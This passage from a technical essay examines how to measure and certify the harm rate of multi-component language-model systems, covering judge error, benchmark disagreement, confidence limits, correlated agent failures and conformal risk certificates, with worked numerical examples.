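### Judges that miss some harms

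Even with a shared scale, the bound can falsely appear to hold if the judge misses a larger share of the harm in the finished system than in its parts. Suppose the worst component's true risk is 2% and the judge detects 90% of its failures, while the assistant's true risk is 3% and the judge detects only half of them. If the judge never raises a false alarm, the measured risks are 1.8% for the component and 1.5% for the assistant, so the bound appears to hold even though the assistant is riskier.

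Such a drop in detection is plausible. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 72.0% after the first stage to 50.9% after the last. At those rates, assuming no false alarms, a system could be 1.4 times as risky as its worst component before the measurements showed any breach of the bound.

More generally, a judge with detection rate s and false-alarm rate a turns a true risk r into a measured risk of

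m = s × r + a × (1 − r).

If s and a are the same for every component and for the system, and s is larger than a, then m rises with r in the same way for all of them. The judge's errors then don't change whether the maximum bound holds. They can still distort the sum bound, because false alarms are counted once in the system's measured risk but once per component in the sum. If s and a differ, the developer has to estimate them separately for each component and for the system. In the example, dividing 1.8% by 0.9 and 1.5% by 0.5 gives the true risks.

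That correction assumes each answer has a right grade. Yu and colleagues compared a language model's grades with an expert's on 30 responses and found that they matched exactly on 77%. The grades differed mainly when the expert inferred a meaning the wording did not state, and semantic risk depends on that kind of judgement.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell show how much the choice of judge can matter. They gave the questions from the five benchmarks to 13 open models, then had each benchmark's scorer (its judging model, instructions and threshold) grade the answers to every benchmark's questions. On ForbiddenQuestions, the benchmark's own scorer rated 97% of the answers unsafe, while the other four rated about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same answers unsafe. If a supplier certified a model with the most lenient of these scorers and a customer tested it with the strictest, a system consisting of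 that model alone could appear about eight times as risky as its only component.

All five benchmarks take their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies, but the scorers measure different things, so they can disagree without any of them being mistaken. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer flags almost anything that resembles an answer, while the one that found 12% requires specific harmful details. Changing the scorer shifted the results more than changing the questions did, with a median standard deviation of 15.5 versus 9.9 percentage points. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call that comparison suggestive because they tested only 13 models.

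### Three measurable definitions

Several researchers have defined risks that a computer can calculate. Alpay and Alakkad (2025), in *Truth-Aware Decoding*, score a language model while it is writing. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and an *oracle*, a checker with a knowledge base, approves some of the words. Let π(x) be the total probability of the approved words after the text x. The risk is

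R(x; ω) = ω(1 − π(x)) + (1 − ω) × [1 if x conflicts with the knowledge base, otherwise 0],

where the weight ω lies between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, the model gives four words probabilities of 42%, 28%, 20% and 10%, and the oracle rejects the last. Then π is 0.9. If ω is 0.5 and the text so far is consistent with the knowledge base, the risk is 0.05.

Even this measure breaks the maximum bound when checkers are combined. Suppose a second checker rejects only the third word, which by itself gives a risk of 0.10. If a word needs approval from both checkers, together they reject 30% of the probability and the risk is 0.15, which is the sum of the two separate risks and more than either. The score rises even though another checker can only make the text safer, because the formula counts the probability the model assigned to words that are then rejected.

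The definition applies to a component that writes text and reveals its word probabilities, so it doesn't fit a retriever. It gives a wrong opening time the same weight as a wrong dose, doesn't count advice that is true but dangerous, and doesn't specify how to average over questions. It also depends on the oracle, because a falsehood the oracle approves adds nothing to the first term. Alpay and Alakkad illustrate the method with a rise in accuracy from 72% to 89%, but these figures come from a worked example, not from tests of a model.

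Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, define the risk of an answer y to a prompt x as

R_G(x, y) = 1 − G("safe" | x, y),

where G is a *guardrail*, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, and G("safe" | x, y) is the probability it gives to the label "safe". Their system checks each claim as a language model writes it, then deletes and rewrites claims that the guardrail flags. From a set of test prompts, they calculate an upper limit on the risk of this whole procedure. As printed, their theorem covers the risk of a single answer, but the proof uses inequalities for averages. If the guardrail gave a fifth of answers a risk of 1 and the rest 0, the average would be 0.2, although a fifth of the answers would be five times as risky.

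The limit applies to the whole procedure and to prompts like those in the test set, which Kang and colleagues took from two collections of harmful requests. It doesn't show how much risk the language model, the guardrail or the rewriting step contributes. More importantly, the guardrail is part of the system and also scores the system's outputs. If it doesn't recognise overdoses for children, it will let them through and then score them as safe.

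In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) use a separate judge and a declared set of conversations. For each of 68 scenarios about cybercrime or about chemical and biological weapons, they generated 100 questions related to a harmful goal and linked those with similar meanings. Their method, C³LLM, draws random sequences of questions, in some versions by following the links. They define risk as the probability that a conversation contains an answer that GPT-4o judges catastrophic, and report a confidence interval for it.

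The result depends on how the questions are chosen, even with the same model and judge. In the cybercrime scenarios, the median interval for Claude Sonnet 4 was 3% to 21% for random questions, some with added text meant to bypass safety training. It was 20% to 47% when each question depended on whether the model had refused the previous one. For DeepSeek-R1, the adaptive questions gave the lower interval, 54% to 81%, compared with 72% to 94% for the random ones. So there is no single "worst" distribution of questions on which to certify every component.

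C³LLM does not cover lesser harms or ordinary customers, and its intervals account for sampling error but not for the judge's mistakes. Because it treats the system, including any built-in filters, as a black box, a developer could apply it to the writer alone and to the whole assistant, with the same questions and judge, and compare the two figures. A developer could do the same with the C-SafeGen score if the guardrail that grades both is not part of either. Neither method assigns a risk to the retriever, so neither can supply every number the maximum bound requires.

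### Whether a safety score measures safety

A test has *construct validity* if it measures what its users think it measures. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports the common criticism that nobody can tell whether a benchmark succeeds without a clear definition of the concept it is meant to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review in which more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition or none. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks by the same researchers, in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *EvalSafetyGap* also warns that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still miss much of what it should cover.

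One way to check a test's validity is to see which other tests it agrees with. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank models. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, ranks models more like tests of reasoning than like other tests of bias. A developer who used it to certify that components are unbiased might instead be measuring how well they reason.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell made a similar comparison for types of harm. For fraud, different benchmarks ranked the models in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.84, slightly higher than the 0.81 between fraud and other harms within one benchmark. For privacy, the figures were 0.29 and 0.69, so switching benchmarks changed the ranking more than switching from privacy to another harm within one benchmark. They describe this analysis as exploratory because benchmarks may use the same label for different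 kinds of question.

Narrower definitions may help. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) argues that construct validity becomes manageable when measuring a single tendency, such as declining harmful requests, instead of safety in general. A separate bound for each type of harm is also more informative than one for the total. Suppose the worst component gives a wrong dose in 2% of runs, and no component leaks private data by itself. If the assistant gives a wrong dose in 0.5% of runs and leaks data in another 1.5%, its total risk is 2% and the maximum bound holds. But the bound fails for privacy, because the assistant leaks data in 1.5% of runs while each component's own rate is zero.

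Definitions also change over time. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from a common safety-engineering definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. They argue that "safety" in AI has since expanded to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and to milder ones, such as reduced emotional wellbeing. They see benefits in this expansion, including pressure on developers to state which harms they have considered, but also costs, including disputes over the purpose of the field and the danger that "safety" becomes too broad to use.

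The practical danger for the maximum bound is comparing old certificates with new tests that count different harms. If the writer's certificate covers only physical injury but the assistant's test also counts serious distress, nobody can tell from the two figures whether combining the components added risk.

### What a rough ranking can do

A team with limited time might object that it doesn't need a validated quantity to decide what to fix first. Yu and colleagues base their estimates for teenagers on rough assumptions about usage, but offer the estimates for setting priorities and comparing systems, not as probabilities of harm or counts of injured people. For those purposes, a twofold error may not matter when the estimates differ by a factor of 14.

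Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results partly support this. They ranked the 13 models under every combination of questions and scorer, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it rated nearly everything unsafe. Google's Gemma-2 was always among the three safest. Two models whose refusal behaviour had been deliberately removed were always among the four least safe, so a rough score would be enough to rule out using them in a pharmacy. The middle of the ranking was much less stable, and one model adapted for finance moved across nine positions. Developers are more likely to be choosing between models in the middle, since they can usually rule out the extremes without a test.

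Ordered grades can also support exact statements, because a threshold turns them into a probability. In the sample of 10,000 conversations, 0.6% had grade 2 or 3, whatever number is assigned to grade 3. This share can be compared with a sum of component failure rates if the coverage condition holds for harms of those grades and the component rates are measured inside the system.

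## Testing a bound on a real pipeline

Suppose the pharmacy claims that its assistant gives harmful answers in at most 2% of runs, because its riskiest component, the writer, has a risk of 2%. A developer could test this claim in five steps:

1. Write down which answers count as harmful, who judges them and which mix of questions the test will use.
2. Freeze every component, including the model versions, prompts, settings and leaflets.
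3. Run the whole assistant, record what each component receives and returns, and use these records to measure the in-system failure rates. The largest rate is the claimed bound.
4. Run the frozen assistant on fresh questions and count the harmful answers.
5. Calculate a 95% upper confidence limit for the assistant's risk and compare it with the bound.

A *95% upper confidence limit* comes from a method that gives a figure at or above the true risk in at least 95% of repeated tests. If 12 of 1,000 fresh runs are harmful, the limit is about 1.9%, which supports the claim. With 13 harmful runs, the limit is about 2.1%, so the test is inconclusive, even though the measured rate is 1.3%. With 30 harmful runs, the 95% *lower* limit is about 2.2%, which is evidence against the claim.

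These calculations assume that the judge's verdicts are correct and the 2% is exact. A pass also applies only to this assistant, so another system built from the same components would need its own test.

### How many runs a test needs

If the true risk is r, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 1%, this chance falls below 5% at 299 runs, so 299 harmless runs support an upper limit of 1% at 95% confidence. The limit after n harmless runs is about 3/n. One harmful run raises the number of runs needed for a 1% limit from 299 to 473, and a second raises it to 628.

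A system can be safe enough and still fail such a test. If its true risk is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without harm. Even at 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

Detecting a broken bound requires a different calculation. Suppose the claimed bound is p₀ and the true risk is p₁, which is higher. For a test that wrongly rejects a true bound 5% of the time and detects the violation 80% of the time, the usual approximation is

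n ≈ (1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)².

Telling a 2% risk from a 1% risk takes about 800 runs, and telling 0.02% from 0.01% takes about 80,000 because harmful runs are a hundred times rarer. Showing that a system with a true risk of 1% is below a bound of 2% takes about 1,000 runs.

All these figures assume independent runs, and repeated runs of the same question aren't independent. Suppose a developer asks 30 questions ten times each, and the assistant always gives the same answer to the same question. The 300 runs then contain only 30 independent results, and if none is harmful, the upper limit is about 9.5% instead of 1%.

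Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, ran into this problem. Three models read saved web pages about chemicals and listed the official hazard statements, and the system kept every statement that a majority reported. From the separate results, the researchers predicted a system risk of 3.6% to 6.2%. The vote's own results on the same runs gave 1.2% to 5.0%. (These ranges reflect different starting assumptions and leave out sampling error.)

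The two ranges overlap, but the 267 usable model calls covered only nine chemicals. All seven failures of one model came from a single chemical. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted chemicals instead of calls, the predicted range widened to 4.8% to 40.7%, and the evidence was no longer enough to distinguish the vote from its best member.

The developer also must choose the number of runs in advance. A team that checks the results every day and stops when they look good will pass too many unsafe systems. Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a test that allows such checking. The score starts at 1 and is multiplied after each run by 1 + λ(y − p₀), where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, p₀ is the success rate to beat, and λ is a positive stake below 1/p₀, chosen before the run. If the chance of success, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds p₀, the score has at most a 5%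 chance of ever reaching 20. The team can therefore stop and issue a certificate as soon as the score reaches 20. In simulations with six different stakes, the rate of false certificates was at most 4.71%.

### Why the largest measured risk is too high

In step 3, the highest measured component risk can overstate the highest true risk. Suppose ten components each have a true risk of exactly 1%, and the developer measures each on 300 separate runs. Each should fail about three times, but some will fail more often by chance. The largest of the ten measured rates averages about 2%, twice the true maximum. A system with a true risk of 1.9% would then appear to satisfy the maximum bound, although it is nearly twice as risky as any of its components.

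This bias follows from the same inequality as the lower limit on a chain's expected loss. It shrinks with more data, to about 0.16 percentage points at 10,000 runs per component, and grows with the number of components. Replacing each measured rate with its upper confidence limit increases the bias by raising the bound further. Upper limits would make sense for a sum bound meant to guarantee safety, but a test of whether the maximum bound is true needs a *lower* limit on the largest component risk.

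A developer can pick the component that looks worst in one batch of runs and measure its risk again in a separate batch, where the selection doesn't inflate the estimate. If the developer picked the wrong component, its true risk is below the maximum, so the mistake makes the bound harder to satisfy.

The developer can also use the second batch to compare the system directly with component k. As shown earlier, the system is riskier than k exactly when harmful runs in which k works are more common than harmless runs in which k fails, so the developer can ignore all other runs. Suppose 10,000 runs contain 60 of the first kind and 30 of the second. If the two kinds were equally common, a split at least this uneven in that direction would occur about once in a thousand tests. This is strong evidence that the system is riskier than k, which would break the maximum bound if k is the worst component.

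### Measuring how often agents fail together

Records of the same runs also show how much component failures overlap. Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment with 18,000 missions is unusually informative because they controlled how much the two agents had in common. The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B. The second ran the same model, a smaller Mistral model, or a Google model, for 6,000 missions each. The missions were retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. The researchers registered their main hypotheses and sample sizes before collecting the results.

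| Second agent | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail | At least one fails | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B (same model) | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 40.3% | 784 |
| Ministral 8B (same company) | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 51.9% | 131 |
| Gemma 3 12B (different company) | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 41.7% | 107 |

The *odds ratio* is the factor by which the odds of the second agent failing rise when the first has failed. It would be 1 if the failures were independent. In that case, the two agents with the same model would both fail on 14.6% of missions, and at least one would fail on 61.9%. The maximum bound is much closer but still too low in all three conditions, by 0.9, 1.1 and 3.8 percentage points.

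Whether changing companies appears to increase shared failure depends on the statistic. Among missions with any failure, both agents failed on 73.6% when the second model came from the same company and on 79.5% when it came from a different one. The odds ratio shows no significant difference between the two conditions. It is less sensitive to differences in how often the models fail, and Ministral 8B fails more often than the others, which adds missions on which it fails alone. Bhardwaj and colleagues disclose that they chose to emphasise the odds ratio after seeing the data.

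Agents in a chain could fail together because the second receives bad work from the first. To check this, the researchers also tested agents that worked separately on the same mission, and these failed together too. In one of those layouts, two agents always used the same model while the third agent's model changed. The association between the unchanged pair did not differ significantly in any of 15 comparisons, so the changes in the other pairs probably came from swapping the third agent's model.

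The experiment doesn't separate a model's identity from its ability, since the replacements differed in both. It also used mid-sized open models on two kinds of task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to stronger models.

### A certificate without assumptions about dependence

Bhardwaj and colleagues turn such measurements into a guaranteed minimum success rate. For four agents, each mission has one of 16 possible patterns of success and failure. The method works as follows:

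1. Measure how often each agent succeeds, and how often each pair succeeds together.
2. Calculate a confidence interval for each of these ten rates, wide enough that all ten are correct together with 95% confidence.
3. Consider every way of assigning probabilities to the 16 patterns that agrees with all ten intervals.
4. Report the lowest probability that any of them gives to all four agents succeeding.

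The last step is a *linear program*, a standard optimisation problem that a computer solves quickly for a few agents. If all the intervals are correct, the true probabilities are among the candidates, so the reported minimum can't be too high. The method assumes that the missions are independent. The number of patterns doubles with each additional agent, so the method is impractical for a chain of fifty.

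Four agents running the same model all succeeded on 53.3% of 717 missions. The certificate based on single agents and pairs guaranteed only 24.6%. Also using the joint success rate for each of the four groups of three agents raised the guarantee to 41.2%.

Most of the shortfall came from sampling error. If the ten measured rates had been exact, the probability that all four agents succeed would have been between 50.8% and 55.7%. The certificate is much lower because it allows for errors in all ten rates at once. An ordinary lower confidence limit on the rate at which all four succeed, computed from the same 717 missions, would be about 50%. The certificate is therefore useful mainly when nobody has observed all the agents on the same missions.

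### Why more data can make a fitted model worse

Fitting a statistical model of the dependence between components is a shortcut that can give wrong estimates. A common choice, the one-factor Gaussian model, assumes that a single hidden influence, such as task difficulty, makes components fail together. Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate the problem with two artificial systems of three components. In both, each component succeeds 60% of the time and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time, but all three succeed together 39.2% of the time in one system and 33.0% in the other.

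The Gaussian model is correct for the first system. It uses only the single and pairwise rates, which are identical in the two systems, so it also estimates 39.2% for the second. As more data is collected, the confidence interval narrows around 39.2% until it lies entirely above the true 33.0%, so the "guaranteed" minimum is almost always too high.

The researchers simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes and counted how often the 95% lower limit was at or below the truth:

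| Missions in each dataset | Gaussian model correct | Gaussian model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 95% | 36% |
| 500 | 96% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 94% | 1% |

The linear program's limit was valid in all 1,600 simulations. It uses the worst value that the data allow for how often all three succeed together, so it requires no guess about that rate.

### A certificate for two stages

For two stages that nobody can recalibrate together, Li builds a certificate from the exact failure rate given earlier, p₁ + p₂ − q₁₂, where q₁₂ is the probability that both stages fail. An auditor doesn't know these numbers, but can calculate upper confidence limits U₁ and U₂ for the failure rates and a lower limit L₁₂ for the overlap. The certificate is then

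risk ≤ U₁ + U₂ − L₁₂.

The certificate uses a lower limit on the overlap because overestimating the overlap would make the system look too safe. If the audit finds no run in which both stages fail, L₁₂ is zero and the certificate reduces to a sum. An auditor needs about 3/q₁₂ runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one joint failure, or about 3,000 runs if the stages fail together once in a thousand runs.

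Li also distinguishes a guarantee about the average pipeline from a guarantee about the one deployed. Each stage in the experiments returns a set of possible labels and fails if the true label is missing. A sample of labelled cases, the *calibration set*, determines how large these label sets are. The standard guarantee for this method averages over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. If half of them would produce a pipeline that fails 6% of the time and the other half one that fails 14% of the time, the average is 10%, but a customer may have bought the 14% pipeline. Auditing the deployed pipeline gives a guarantee for that pipeline.

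*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) sets one risk budget for the whole system and divides it among the stages, but its guarantee also holds only on average.

Li tested six open language models on two collections of network traffic, which gave 12 combinations. The stages together had a nominal failure budget of 10%, and the measured failure rate averaged 7.3%. The certificates averaged:

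| Method | Certified upper limit |
|---|---|
| Sum of the stages' audited limits, U₁ + U₂ | 10.6% |
| With the overlap correction, U₁ + U₂ − L₁₂ | 9.9% |
| Direct audit of whether either stage failed | 8.6% |

The direct audit does best because it needs one confidence limit instead of three. These results used 3,500 test cases for one collection and 1,376 for the other. An earlier audit with 397 and 109 cases gave an average direct limit of 12.4%, worse than the nominal 10% available without any audit. Even with the larger samples, the direct limit was below 10% for only 38 of the 60 calibrated pipelines.

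In an earlier version of the experiment, the average correlation between stage failures was 0.78, but the second stage's labels only renamed the first stage's categories, so both stages were doing the same task. When the second stage had a different task, the average fell to the 0.30 mentioned earlier.

The remaining correlation hardly depended on whether both stages used the same model. On the collection where failures did overlap, it was 0.513 with the same model and 0.509 with different models. Li attributes this correlation to cases that are hard for every model. Bhardwaj and colleagues did find a clear effect of sharing a model. The results may differ because Li trained each model separately for the two tasks. Neither result is a safe substitute for measuring the overlap in a new pipeline.

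### What invalidates a certificate

A certificate describes particular components with a particular mix of inputs. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, by Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), states what would undermine its own guarantees. It proposes three layers of checks for AI agents and illustrates them with a care-home robot. The user layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and policies, the operational layer checks whether the robot is certified to act in its surroundings, and the functional layer controls its movements.

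By the chain rule, the chance that all three layers work is the product of their success rates, each measured in runs where the earlier layers worked. With illustrative rates of 95%, 94% and 96%, that chance is 85.7%.

A model update can change any of these figures. Bensalem and colleagues note that the contracts stay the same after an update, but that someone must estimate the probabilities again from new runs. If the middle figure fell from 94% to 90%, the total would fall to 82.1%.

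Replacing one component can also change the failure rate of another. In a smaller experiment, Bhardwaj and colleagues gave the first role to Grok 4.5 and kept Mistral Small in the second. The second agent's failure rate was 5.9%, compared with 37.2% when it followed another copy of Mistral Small. If a developer certified Mistral Small behind Grok and later replaced Grok with the cheaper Mistral Small, the certificate would understate the second agent's failure rate by a factor of six.

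Shifted inputs can be even more damaging. Li took traffic classifiers calibrated on one collection and ran them on the other. In all 12 tests, the classifier's set omitted the correct label in every one of 2,000 cases. Two of the models still ranked the correct label first more than 77% of the time, but their confidence in it had become too low for it to be included. The failure was at least visible, because 96% to 100% of the sets were empty, but a writer model that receives unfamiliar questions may give no such warning.

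Zhang also warns that calibration doesn't transfer between systems and that the assumptions behind it can stop holding over time. Bensalem and colleagues want guarantees to weaken in proportion to how far conditions have moved from those in the contract. They acknowledge that this requires a way to measure how much plans differ in meaning, which doesn't yet exist for language models.

Feedback between stages is a separate problem because it can lead to plans unlike those in the original test. If furniture blocks the care-home robot's path, the functional layer reports this to the layers above, and the user layer may produce a new plan that depends on what went wrong. Each extra pass through the layers is also another opportunity for harm. The test should therefore treat the complete task, including all revisions, as one run.

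Each step in an agent's run also depends on the steps before it, so a hundred steps don't count as a hundred independent tests. Bensalem and colleagues know of no method that fully solves this problem for their layers. Their contracts also cover only one agent, and the researchers warn that messages from other agents can mislead it even if no single message is malicious.

One of their formulas is wrong and overstates safety. It starts from the guaranteed minimum of 77% implied by the separate failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8%, then adds the 2% overlap for each of the three pairs of layers. The resulting lower limit of 83.0% exceeds the 82.6% that they calculate exactly from the same figures. Li's rule allows adding overlaps only for pairs whose links form no loop. With three layers, that means two pairs, which gives a valid minimum of 81%.

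### Testing the components or the whole system

For one finished system, testing the whole usually takes fewer runs than testing each component. Suppose a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that a system of ten components has a risk below 1%. A direct test needs 299 harmless runs. Under the sum bound, the developer must show with the same confidence that all ten components are below 0.1%, which takes about 5,300 failure-free runs per component. If the maximum bound were known to hold, each component would need only about 530 runs, but the ten tests together would still take more runs than the direct test. The direct test also catches emergent harm and needs no assumption about how failures overlap.

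When many systems share the same parts, testing the parts separately can take far fewer runs than testing each system. If each of the ten components comes in three versions, there are 59,049 possible systems. Testing each one directly would take about 17.7 million runs. Testing the 30 versions separately would take about 159,000 and, through the sum bound, give a 95% guarantee for any one of the systems. That guarantee requires the coverage condition to hold and each version's failure rate to stay within its limit whatever the other nine components are. The Grok experiment gives good reason to doubt the second requirement.

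Component tests could also help with very rare failures. Suppose the pharmacy wants its assistant to give harmful answers at most once in a million runs. Testing the assistant directly would take about 3 million runs without a harmful answer. If the writer drafts a harmful answer at most once in a thousand runs, and the checker misses at most one in a thousand of *those drafts*, the assistant meets the target. We can multiply the two limits without assuming independence because the checker's limit applies only to harmful drafts. About 3,700 failure-free tests of each component would support both limits with 95% confidence.

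Finding 3,700 harmful drafts is difficult. If the writer produces one harmful draft per thousand runs, collecting that many would take about 3.7 million runs, more than the direct test requires. Engineers can write harmful drafts themselves or prompt the writer to produce them, but the checker may catch those more easily than the writer's natural mistakes.
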